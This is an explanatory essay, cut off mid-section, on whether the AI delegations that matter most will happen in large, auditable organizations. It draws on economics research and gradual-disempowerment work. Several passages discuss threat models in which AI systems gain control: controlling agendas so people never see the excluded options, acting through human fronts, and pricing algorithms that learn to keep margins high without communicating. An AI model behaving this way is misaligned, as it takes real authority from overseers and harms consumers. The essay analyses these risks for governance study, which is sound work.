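# Would the AI Delegation That Matters Most Sit in Large, Auditable Organizations?

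## What is being delegated, and what would make it decisive

AI delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise have made. A bank delegates when it lets software approve loans, and so does a shopper who lets an AI assistant choose and pay for groceries. A human may still sign off on the result. The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from splitting a job into parts, because whoever delegates also hands over some authority and responsibility, and somebody has to account for the outcome.

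Much of the current interest in delegation to AI concerns agents, which *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* defines as systems that can independently pursue long and complex sequences of actions towards a goal. Agents typically use tools such as a browser, a programming environment or a payment account. People seem to supervise agents less as they get used to them. The technology news site The Decoder reported on a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own coding agent, which found that new users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often.

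Some researchers fear what they call gradual disempowerment, in which many delegations to AI, each sensible on its own, together leave people with little influence over the economy, culture and the state. One hopeful reply is that the delegations that matter most will happen in large firms, banks, utilities and governments. These keep records and answer to auditors and regulators, so society could see what was happening and set limits. Judging that reply requires knowing what makes a delegation matter.

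### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the standard statement of the argument. It asks why economies, states and cultures serve human wishes tolerably well. Part of the answer is that people steer them explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger part, it argues, is that institutions cannot run without human labor and thought. Firms pay workers, who then have money to spend, so firms make what workers want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and payments for labor have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and willing officials. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order.

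If AI systems do the same work better and more cheaply, this dependence weakens, and money no longer flows mainly to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a "rentier state", a country whose government is funded by oil revenue and can ignore the public. The comparison supports only part of the argument, since oil states still employ human clerks and soldiers.

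Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that do not, so each delegates a little more to AI. This can happen without anyone planning it or any machine disobeying. People also cannot simply rely on one institution to correct another. If the state redistributes the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops needing them.

An earlier paper, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), made a related point about a single person. It simulated someone who repeatedly chooses among several actions while an AI system suggests the best one and slightly changes its value. A nudge 1/200 the size of the random fluctuations was enough to make one action increasingly likely to win out. This is a toy model, and the result probably occurs because a push in a constant direction adds up over time while random fluctuations cancel out.

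*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper considers disempowerment existential only if it is permanent and no realistic way back remains.

A firm that holds back alone loses business to firms that don't, so most proposals to limit delegation call for agreed limits. Kulveit and colleagues list rules that would require human oversight of critical decisions, cap AI autonomy in particular fields and restrict what AI systems may own. They expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, because firms gain more by evading a limit the more value it sacrifices, and if only some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least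 say. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the argument and is even more pessimistic about enforcement. He asks what would stop an AI system from using a willing human as a front, and how useful oversight is when the overseers know they will lose their jobs if they slow things down.

Open-weight models make it more pressing to ask who would fall outside a limit on delegation. Anyone can download these models' parameters, the numbers that determine their behavior, then adapt the models and run them on their own hardware. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch how customers use it, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's machine. The think tank CFG notes in *Beyond the binary* that nobody can contain such models after release and that others can retrain them to get around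 their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. The 2026 edition, as IISD summarized it, found their misuse especially hard to prevent and trace. Any limit on delegation therefore has to account for people who already have the means to exceed it, though how much they could do with these models is disputed.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

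Limits of this kind usually require a human to approve certain decisions. Approval keeps that person in control only if they have real authority as well as formal authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), a paper on the economics of the firm, defines *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but often very little real authority.

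Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must pick one project out of several. With probability E the boss learns what the projects are worth, and then she takes her favorite, which brings her B. The more effort she spends, the higher E is. When she has learned nothing, a blind choice could land her with a disaster, so she signs whatever an informed subordinate proposes. He is informed with probability e, and his favorite project brings her αB on average, where α is a number above 0 and up to 1 that measures how well their interests agree. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

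EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The subordinate has no right to decide, but in practice he decides with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose he is replaced by an AI system that always has a sound proposal ready (e = 1), and the manager looks properly into one proposal in twenty (E = 0.05). The system's choice then stands 95% of the time. If α is 0.9, the manager expects 0.905B, compared with 0.9B if she had given away the right to decide, so keeping her formal authority gains her only 0.005B.

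The formula also implies that she has little reason to look harder. A small increase in E gains her B(1 − eα) per unit, which shrinks towards zero as the system becomes better informed and closer to her wishes. If the system is perfectly obedient (α = 1) and always knows the answer (e = 1), she loses nothing by signing everything. The disempowerment argument still applies, because the harm falls outside the firm, on the workers and citizens it no longer needs. Most managers also face overload and urgent deadlines, which Aghion and Tirole say push real authority downwards too.

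Something close to this happened at Cigna, a large American health insurer, according to the news organization ProPublica. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A Cigna program compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures the company accepted for it, and doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. If the account is right, the doctors held formal authority, but real authority lay with the executives who drew up the list. So when the person who signs loses control, it may pass to other people, who exercise it through the machine.

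*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a usable test of whether an approval is genuine: the person must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. An approval that passes this test may still not be genuine if the system chose the options. In *Behavioural feasible set*, the economist Park (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI, and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off.

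The distinction also helps answer the economist Tyler Cowen's objection to the disempowerment argument. As Mowshowitz presents it, Cowen assumed that humans would own all AI systems and would therefore control them. But ownership is formal authority. Mowshowitz answers that many owners will let their systems run on their own because this is more efficient, and that owners who refuse will lose to those who do so. His answer depends on competitive pressure, which may be strong in some industries and weak in others.

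### When a delegation is decisive

In social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, a coalition is decisive if its members together can settle the outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to do so. Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organization, use this concept in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) to model the loss of collective human control. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

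On a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take over two of the seats, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, only one of the ten is all human. Human disenfranchisement occurs when people drop out of the process. If the board shrinks to three members, for example, two are enough to carry a vote. Under agenda control, the board keeps all five human members, but an AI system selects the options they see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called this the subtlest mechanism, since people never learn about the options the system left out.

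The model's formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also fit that description, so it matters who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions are left. For high-stakes fields such as the military and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions.

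These measures describe who can settle a choice within a given body. Whether a delegation changes who steers a whole economy also depends on its effects outside that body, which can arise in four ways.

One way delegation could become decisive is through volume. In Boudreaux's words, "thousands or millions of these very reasonable decisions" can add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. For example, no single household purchase matters, but consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, so agents that shopped for everyone would strongly influence what the economy produces.

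A delegation can also matter because many other people's decisions pass through it. Park describes "stacked delegation", in which a firm hands its judgment to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. The firm can rewrite its prompts and workflow but cannot undo the vendor's training. Park tested an open-weight model on 20 business decisions, each between two options, before and after the training that instills a vendor's values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it good reason to. These were written scenarios, not decisions in working firms, but the results suggest how one choice by a vendor could affect all of its customers at once.

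Delegation can also force competitors to move faster. Suppose a freight broker stops requiring human sign-off and quotes prices in seconds. Rivals who wait for a manager lose orders until they do the same. The broker need not be large, but it must be able to serve enough customers to hurt its rivals' business.

Difficulty of reversal, the last of the four, can apply to a single task or to a whole arrangement, and the two are easy to confuse. Tomašev and colleagues apply it to single tasks, contrasting a draft email, which one can throw away, with an executed trade or a deleted database, which has lasting effects. An arrangement can be hard to undo even if every action under it is trivial. RAND gives three reasons: the AI systems in control would have to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and systems that many institutions had built into their work would be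 hard to remove. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the loss of skill can begin early, because firms and workers stop investing in abilities that they expect machines to take over. Cigna's program scores high on volume but fairly low on difficulty of reversal, because the company could have hired more doctors, though at some expense.

### Size and auditability

The hopeful reply pairs "large" with "auditable". Organizations are often both, but the two words mean different things. An organization is auditable if it keeps records that an outsider with legal powers can inspect and has staff who answer for those records, whether or not anyone audits it well. Size here means the number of staff, so a person or firm with few employees counts as a small actor even if it controls a great deal of money or computing power.

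| | Auditable | Hard to audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Large** | A large bank, whose supervisors can demand its loan files | A large private group that works through holding companies in several countries and publishes little |
| **Small** | A licensed broker with five employees and a legal duty to record client orders | A person at home who runs agents on an open-weight model |

Which of these are regulated depends on the rule. A rule for organizations above a certain number of staff applies to the bank and the private group, though inspectors could readily check only the bank. A rule tied to a license applies to the bank and the broker, and neither rule applies to the person at home. How much this matters depends on coverage, the share of all delegation, weighted by economic importance, that takes place where a rule applies and somebody can check.

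There are four views about where the decisive delegations will sit. The hopeful one is that large organizations will make them, because their decisions have the widest effects and leave records. A second is that households and small firms will together delegate so much, with nobody watching, that the total outweighs what any bank or ministry delegates. A third is that the total doesn't matter, because a few small actors with capable agents could set a pace that everyone else has to match. The fourth is that the decisive delegations will sit with the intermediaries (model providers, cloud providers, banks and payment networks) that carry the delegations of large and small actors alike.

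## The view that large organizations will make the delegations that count

Nobody seems to have made the full case for this hopeful view, but its parts appear separately in economics, writing on AI safety and proposals for regulation. Together they make this argument. Large organizations own most productive assets and make most sales. A change in how one of them makes decisions can affect the whole economy, while changes at small firms tend to cancel out. Large organizations can also pay for more and better AI than most people can, so the systems acting for them will usually negotiate better terms. Governments can find these organizations, read their records and punish them. A limit that applied only to large organizations would therefore cover most of the delegation that matters.

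Kulveit and colleagues hold part of this view, because they are concerned with large-scale systems such as the economy and the state, but they doubt that agreed limits would last. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, relies on there being few firms to regulate. It would cover the makers of the most advanced AI systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and it estimates that the United States has five to ten such firms. But far more organizations delegate decisions to these systems than develop them. The economists whose work supports the claims about firm size were not writing about AI delegation.

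### Where assets and output lie

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, measured how much of American business belongs to the largest companies. The federal tax authority, the IRS, has published yearly tables since 1918 that sort corporations into size bands and list the number of corporations in each band, along with totals such as assets, sales or profits. The edge of a band rarely falls at the top 1%, so the economists fitted a generalized Pareto curve to the bands and used it to estimate the top 1%'s share. This type of curve suits populations where a few members hold most of the total. Using another type of curve, or adding up the top bands, gave almost identical results.

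The top 1% of corporations by assets held 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. The share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. When Kwon and colleagues ranked corporations by sales instead, the top 1% made 60% of sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018. In a third series, which ranks profitable corporations by net income, the top 1% earned 60% of the total in 1918 and 79% in 1974, when the series ends.

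Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale after that. Large firms therefore gained share under quite different technologies, which is some reason to doubt that AI will spread production among small ones. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether the trend will last.

The 97% figure overstates how much production large firms control. Suppose a bank lends $10 million to a manufacturer that builds a factory. The bank lists the loan as an asset and the manufacturer lists the building, so the same $10 million counts twice, and the bank doesn't run the factory. Balance sheets also omit most leased property, so a small firm that rents its shop and machines reports very few assets. Kwon and colleagues found no sign that leasing explains the rise in concentration, but leasing could still affect the level of concentration.

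Sales are a better guide, though they involve double counting too. A supermarket that buys goods for $75 and sells them for $100 records $100 in sales but adds only $25 to output. Jobs are spread more evenly than either. Kwon and colleagues estimated from census data that the top 1% of firms by employment had 55% of jobs in 1979 and around 60% in the 2010s. Jobs may be the best of these measures for judging where delegation could happen, because a firm that delegates to AI hands over work its staff would have done. They would become a poor measure once firms had handed over most of their work, because those firms might have few staff left.

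The top 1% of US corporations is also a large group, about 58,000 of the 5.8 million that existed in 2010. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), a fact sheet from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, lists only 21,041 large businesses (those with 500 or more employees). The years differ, and one business group may file several tax returns, but many of the richest corporations probably have relatively few employees. A rule that applies only above a certain number of employees would miss them. This matters for the hopeful view, which assumes that regulators watch the organizations that own the most.

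### Why one large firm can outweigh many small ones

Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that a firm with a tenth of all sales can matter far more than a thousand small firms that together sell the same amount. He wanted to know whether events inside single firms, such as a strike or a successful new product, could be part of why economies speed up and slow down.

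Suppose an economy has N firms that don't buy from one another. Each firm's sales grow or shrink every year by a random percentage, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, and no firm's luck depends on any other's. If w₁ is the first firm's share of total sales, g₁ its growth rate, and so on, then the economy grows by

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_N g_N.

The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, and multiplying a term by w multiplies its variance by w². Every growth rate has variance s², so the variance of the economy's growth is

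s²(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²).

The standard deviation is the square root of this:

aggregate volatility = s × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²).

Size counts more than in proportion because the formula squares each firm's share.

With 10,000 equal firms, each firm's share is 0.0001 and its square is 0.00000001. The squares add up to 0.0001, whose square root is 0.01. Gabaix estimated the volatility s at about 12% a year for the 100 largest American firms. If all 10,000 firms were that volatile, the economy would vary by only 0.12% a year, because good and bad years at different firms would almost cancel out.

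Now suppose one firm has 10% of sales and the other 9,999 share the rest equally. The large firm's squared share is 0.01, while all the other squares add up to about 0.000081. The square root of the total is just over 0.1, so the economy varies by about 1.2%, ten times as much as before. The large firm causes about 99% of the variance. A thousand firms with 0.01% of sales each would together sell as much as the large firm but cause only a thousandth as much variance.

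Real economies lie between these two examples. Gabaix estimated the square root of the summed squares at 5.3% for the United States in 2008 and 22% for the average country. With s at 12%, the American figure implies that shocks to single firms make the country's productivity vary by about 0.63% a year. After allowing for the extra labor and capital that firms use when productivity rises, he estimated that GDP would vary by 1.7%, roughly the size of actual business cycles. He also found in American data that shocks specific to the 100 largest firms could explain about a third of the variation in output growth.

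The effect can be stronger in small countries. Gabaix cites an estimate that the phone maker Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth in 2000. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that shocks to large firms help explain why smaller countries and those more open to trade have more volatile economies.

One of Gabaix's assumptions applies well to AI. He argues that if Walmart doubled its number of supermarkets, it would not become steadier as a growing collection of independent shops would, because the new stores would face the same company-wide shocks. Similarly, if Walmart let an AI system decide what to order, one flaw in the system could affect every store. Thousands of independent grocers using different systems would make different mistakes, but they might all make the same ones if they used the same model.

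The result is less useful for judging a slow trend. Gabaix's formula describes how far growth strays from its average, and gradual disempowerment would be a change in the average. If every firm handed another 5% of its decisions to AI this year, the economy would hand over another 5%, whether it had ten firms or ten million. Small firms would count in proportion to their share of the economy. So the granular result supports the hopeful view when a large firm makes an unusual choice, but much less when all firms are moving in the same direction.

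Some large organizations also deserve watching because many other firms depend on them. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) showed that when industries buy from one another, the structure of the network determines how quickly separate shocks cancel out as the economy is divided into more and smaller parts. They cancel out more slowly if many industries depend on the same few suppliers. Providers of payments, credit and electricity are plausible examples. A shop that keeps its own staff and makes its own decisions still can't take cards if the payment network is down, and a sound business may miss payroll if its bank's software freezes its credit line.

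Gabaix's measure allows for some of this. He uses a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten, which implies that a small productivity gain at one firm raises the whole economy's productivity by that gain times the ratio of the firm's sales to GDP. The calculation doesn't require knowing who the firm's customers are. But the theorem concerns small changes, and a blackout is a large one, so a power grid's yearly sales probably understate the damage from losing it for a week.

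Many of these hubs belong to large organizations. Kwon and colleagues report that in the 2010s the top 1% of corporations held 96% of corporate assets in finance and 97% in a sector that combines utilities with transport and communications. The figure was 63% in construction and 47% in agriculture. The case for watching large organizations is therefore much stronger for banks and grids than for builders and farms.

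### Unequal budgets for machine reasoning

Large organizations may also get more out of each delegation, because they can afford better AI. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) considers a popular remedy for disempowerment, which is to give everyone an AI system that faithfully represents their interests. He asks whether corporations and states would have such representatives too. Anyone who thinks they wouldn't has to explain why the richest buyers would go without. If they did, their representatives would probably be much more capable than most people's, since longer reasoning and more copies of a model require more computing power, which costs money.

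A large company can already hire better lawyers than the customer who sues it, and Kulveit thinks AI would make this imbalance worse. The company's lawyers are still people, so a clever opponent sometimes outthinks them, but a person with a cheap model would seldom outthink a company running a far stronger one at full power.

Kulveit also expects companies to gain more than individuals from replacing human thought with AI. A company today has to spread its thinking over many employees, who lose information and struggle to coordinate. Its AI systems could share information freely and pursue one strategy, while systems that each served a different person would find it harder to act together. Individuals would face this disadvantage even if companies used the same models and only ran more copies. He still thinks personal representatives would help a little, but he would prefer something like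 a state that sets out to empower its citizens.

He concedes that nobody has a good theory of how differences in reasoning power affect the bargains people reach. Some early evidence comes from *Project Deal*, a marketplace Anthropic ran for a week in its San Francisco office, with its Claude models acting for both buyers and sellers. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that 69 employees took part in December 2025, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and at what price, then handled all the negotiations. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents didn't realize they were losing out.

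*Project Deal* was a small, low-stakes experiment in which colleagues traded household goods, a different setting from a bank negotiating with a borrower. But *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) also cites several early studies in which the less capable agent predictably lost. Failing to notice the loss may matter as much as the loss, because people who think they got a fair deal have no reason to pay for a better agent or complain to a regulator.

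How much a bigger budget helps depends on the task. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish between having access to agents at all, having good ones and having many. Many agents can try different approaches at once, and some research finds that this helps more on harder tasks. But the benefit can shrink sharply when the agents are too alike, because they duplicate one another's work. Wealth is still an advantage with open-weight models, since using them well takes computing power and engineering skill.

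Sharp and colleagues also describe how the gap could narrow. The price of running models has been falling, and a cheap model may become good enough for most everyday tasks. Small firms could then do work that used to need a large staff. A cheap model can find a household the best electricity tariff, so the household may not need a better one. Money probably matters most in direct contests, such as two investment funds trading against each other, where each side needs a better agent than the other's.

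Advocates of personal agents have proposed giving everyone a basic agent and using credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* says neither is likely to solve the problem easily. It also points out that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users, so more delegation by individuals would not necessarily favor large companies everywhere.

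The argument from budgets poses a problem for the hopeful view because it concerns money rather than staff. A trading firm with five employees and a billion dollars could outspend many large retailers on computing power, so spending on AI would be a better test than headcount. If a bank's AI can outthink a customer's because the bank spends more, it may also outthink the supervisor's for the same reason, which would make oversight harder.

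### Fewer targets with more to lose

Regulators have limited time, and they can cover more of the economy by examining large organizations. The SBA Office of Advocacy counts about 36.2 million small businesses, roughly 1,700 for every large one, and 29.8 million of them have no employees. An agency able to examine 500 businesses a year would need 42 years to examine all the large ones and more than 70,000 years to examine the small ones. It could examine the largest hundred in a few months, and Gabaix found that the sales of the top 100 American firms have averaged 29% of GDP.

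Inspection also requires records, and a large company needs these to pay its staff, file its accounts and defend itself in court. An investigator who suspects that nobody really reviewed a loan can ask for the file, the name of the person who approved it and the time they spent. Without records, it would have been hard to find out how little time doctors at the insurer Cigna spent on each denial. Someone running agents at home may keep no logs and may not be required to.

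A licensed business also has more to lose. Suppose a bank could save $50 million by dropping a human review that the law requires, and has a 5% chance of being caught. A penalty deters the bank only if the loss multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the savings, so the loss has to be more than $1 billion. Losing its license could easily cost a large bank that much. A fine of any size can take little more than $10,000 from a person with $10,000 in savings and no license. The threat of losing a license is less convincing for the very largest banks, because regulators know that closing one would hurt millions of customers.

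Large firms can also usually comply more cheaply. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, small businesses generate $265 in revenue for every dollar they spend on federal paperwork, while large businesses generate $572. Much of this difference probably comes from fixed costs. A company that already employs lawyers and compliance officers can give them a new rule on AI, while the owner of a small shop would have to learn the rule or pay somebody who knew it. The same office quotes an estimate that federal regulation costs manufacturers with fewer than 50 staff $50,100 per employee each year, compared with just over $29,000 for the average manufacturer. The estimate comes from the National Association of Manufacturers, a lobby group with an interest in making regulation look expensive, but it is plausible that small manufacturers pay more per employee.

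### How much of the economy is small?

The SBA Office of Advocacy attributes 43.5% of American GDP to firms with fewer than 500 employees. If that is right, a limit on large organizations would miss nearly half the economy, as well as the decisions households make.

The 43.5% figure is for 2014, though the fact sheet of February 2026 gives it without a year. The fact sheet's source list refers to a study of the years 1998 to 2014. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Small Businesses Generate 44 Percent of U.S. Economic Activity* (2019), a press release about that study, confirms the date and shows that small businesses' share fell from 48.0% in 1998. Over those years, the output of small businesses grew by 1.4% a year after inflation, and that of large businesses by 2.5%. Had both rates continued, small businesses' share would have fallen to about 41% by 2025.

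The 43.5% figure also seems to describe only part of GDP. Small businesses produced $5.9 trillion in 2014, according to the press release. If that was 43.5% of the total, the total was about $13.6 trillion, but American GDP that year was about $17.6 trillion. *Small Business GDP* (Kobe 2012), an earlier study for the same office, measured private nonfarm GDP, which leaves out government and farms. The later study probably used a similar base. $5.9 trillion is about a third of all GDP. Much of the missing output comes from government, which the hopeful view counts among the large organizations.

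Better figures may not arrive soon, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP statistics, announced in February 2026 that it would no longer regularly produce small-business statistics (*Small Business*, 2026). The bureau says the United States has no consistent and comprehensive measure of small-business activity. Its most detailed estimates by firm size are for 2017. Georgi, Morrow and Highfill (2021), in *Updated and Expanded Small Business Statistics*, found that firms with at least 5,000 employees accounted for 41.3% of private gross output, a measure close to sales, and 33.8% of private jobs.

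The answer also depends on the cutoff between small and large firms. In the table, the SBA office's figures cover firms with fewer than 500 employees, and Georgi and colleagues' figures cover firms with fewer than 100.

| Measure | Staff below | Year of data | Small firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, probably private nonfarm only | 500 | 2014 | 43.5% |
| Private jobs | 500 | 2022 | 45.9% |
| Private payroll | 500 | 2022 | 38.7% |
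| Private receipts | 500 | 2022 | 35.0% |
| Private jobs | 100 | 2017 | 34.6% |
| Private wages | 100 | 2017 | 28.4% |

A firm with 400 employees probably has an accountant and a personnel department, so it is hardly a small actor. But firms with fewer than 100 employees still provide over a third of private jobs. If delegation matters because of its volume, a rule for large organizations would leave out a significant share of it. This objection is weaker for delegation at hubs such as power grids, which small firms rarely run.

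Some small firms already answer to regulators, though the SBA office's fact sheet doesn't count them. It does report that small firms bear about 67% of the paperwork burden from the IRS, 48% from the agency that oversees trucking safety, and 28% from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Many of the smallest firms also work in licensed professions. Georgi and colleagues found that health care and professional services, which include law, accounting and engineering, paid about 30% of wages at firms with fewer than ten employees. A regulator could in principle ask such firms how they use AI. At present, though, neither a trucking company's tax return nor its safety inspection would normally show whether a person or an AI system decided which driver to dismiss.

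## The view that many small delegations add up

Some people worry that hundreds of millions of small delegations to AI will together come to determine what things cost, what sells and how people habitually think and act. For example, a hairdresser lets an app set her prices, her customers let AI assistants choose a salon, and one customer asks a chatbot how to answer an angry message from his sister. Regulators have little reason to look at any of these delegations, and if one goes badly the damage stays small. If the people who worry about this are right, a limit on large organizations could miss the delegations that matter most, even if every bank and ministry obeyed it.

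Small delegations are hard to see partly because governments regulate workers much more than software. Kulveit and colleagues point out that hiring a person brings minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems have few equivalents. Governments also learn about hiring through these obligations. A shop owner has to inform the tax office when taking on a clerk, but usually informs nobody when subscribing to an AI service. National statistics might not reveal the change either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a form of disempowerment in which the economy grows quickly and people remain well off, while AI systems make an increasing share of economic decisions.

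The academic papers closest to this view are about networks of AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, might emerge from many agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent is generally intelligent. People might also be part of this "patchwork AGI". Developers could test a single system for general intelligence, but there might be no clear moment when a network becomes generally intelligent, so it could go unrecognized. The paper concludes that making such a network safe is more like governing a system than aligning one agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), whose many co-authors include Kulveit, also treats risks from many AI systems as a separate subject.

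Both papers suggest that inspecting agents one at a time could miss something important. But the worry about small delegations only requires agents to act alike, not to work together as they must in a patchwork AGI.

### Why ten thousand small choices may not cancel out

Suppose N shops each let an AI system set their prices. Each shop's price differs from what its owner would have charged by a random amount with standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two shops' differences is r. If r is 0, knowing that one shop has overcharged doesn't help predict whether the others have. If r is 1, they all overcharge or undercharge together.

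To find the variance of the average, start with the variance of the sum. The N shops contribute s² each. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of shops also contributes a covariance of rs². Averaging means dividing the sum by N, which divides its variance by N²:

[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²/N + r·s²(1 − 1/N).

If s is 1 and N is 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.01 when r is 0, as it was for Gabaix's 10,000 equal firms. When r is 0.1, the variance is about 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, 32 times as large.

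Adding more shops hardly reduces the variation in the average. As N grows, the term s²/N shrinks towards zero, but the other term approaches rs², so the standard deviation never falls below s√r. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of 10,000 shops, or of a million, varies about as much as the average of ten independent ones.

Small firms whose results are slightly correlated can matter as much as one very large firm. Even a correlation of 0.01, too weak to notice by comparing two shops, gives a standard deviation of 0.1. Gabaix's formula gives the same volatility for an economy in which one firm has a tenth of all sales and thousands of small, independent firms have the rest.

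A correlation of 0.1 would arise if a tenth of the variance in each shop's errors came from something all the shops shared, such as an AI model, and the rest came from each shop's own circumstances. But like Gabaix's formula, this one describes random variation, not a consistent bias. If every agent slightly prefers famous brands, the average agent has the same preference, however many agents there are.

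Economists who study financial crises describe some institutions as "systemic as part of a herd". A small investment fund can usually fail without hurting anyone but its investors. But if a thousand small funds own the same assets and have the same limits on risk, a fall in prices may force them all to sell, as each sale lowers prices further and pushes more funds past their limits. A supervisor who inspected the funds one by one might have found each one prudent.

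Regulation can lead many firms to act alike. The Systemic Risk Centre (2015), a research center at the London School of Economics, warned that banks would all buy or all sell at once if regulators made them use the same approved risk models. A law requiring small firms to use a certified AI system could have a similar effect. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *The systemic risk of international financial regulation (Part 2)* quotes Avinash Persaud, a former director of a risk managers' association, who argued that a resilient financial system needs institutions that value and trade the same assets differently.

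The comparison with finance is limited because funds that sell the same asset hurt one another within hours, while two hairdressers in different towns can use the same app without affecting each other. Small delegations matter collectively only if they can affect a whole market or society. Researchers have looked at how they might do this through prices, demand and habits.

### Prices

German petrol stations offer perhaps the best evidence that small delegations can change a market. AI pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. It takes in costs, sales and competitors' prices, and learns from experience which prices earn the most. According to its developers, a large majority of their customers let it run without human intervention.

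Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, measured how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time, so the economists had a detailed price history for the whole country. But stations don't have to report whether a person or an algorithm chose the price, so the economists had to infer this.

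Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that the team looked for abrupt changes in how often a station adjusted its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. If at least two of these four changed within four weeks, the team assumed the station had adopted the software. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

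Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. An ambitious manager might buy the software and also find other ways to raise margins. To allow for this, the economists used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of support from the brand's headquarters, which shouldn't depend on who manages any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% overall but had no effect on margins at stations without a local competitor. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and the increase was almost 40%.

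These results closely fit the worry about small delegations. In a town with two stations, margins don't change when the first adopts the software, but they rise by more than a third when the second does. Someone who examined either purchase alone would see a petrol station buying ordinary business software. Drivers might not notice the increase either, which a 2021 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues put at 3.2 cents a litre in two-station markets, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

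The stations' behavior suggests why margins rose. Where all stations had the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Cutting prices then brings in few extra customers, because the rival matches the cut before many drivers have switched. In the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, so the algorithms may have needed that time to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

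Clark and Ershov say a company that adopts such software on its own wouldn't break competition law in most countries. The law mainly targets agreements between competitors, and these algorithms may keep prices high without any communication. Germany's system for publishing prices may even have helped them do this, because it gave them data to learn from and a perfect view of rivals' prices.

Evidence from Sweden is less worrying. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses data showing exactly which stations used which algorithms between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful used AI. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This doesn't necessarily contradict the German study, because most of the Swedish stations with AI probably competed with stations that didn't have it, and German stations in that position gained nothing. Still,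 the large effect comes only from the German study, which had to infer which stations used the software.

The German stations are also an imperfect example of small actors, because most carry a brand name and six brands sell 84% of the fuel. The economists' method relies on headquarters influencing what stations do. A rule that applied only to large organizations could have reached many of the stations through Aral and Shell, the two largest brands.

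### Demand

Petrol stations affected prices by reacting to their neighbors, but shopping agents could change demand just by judging products in the same way.

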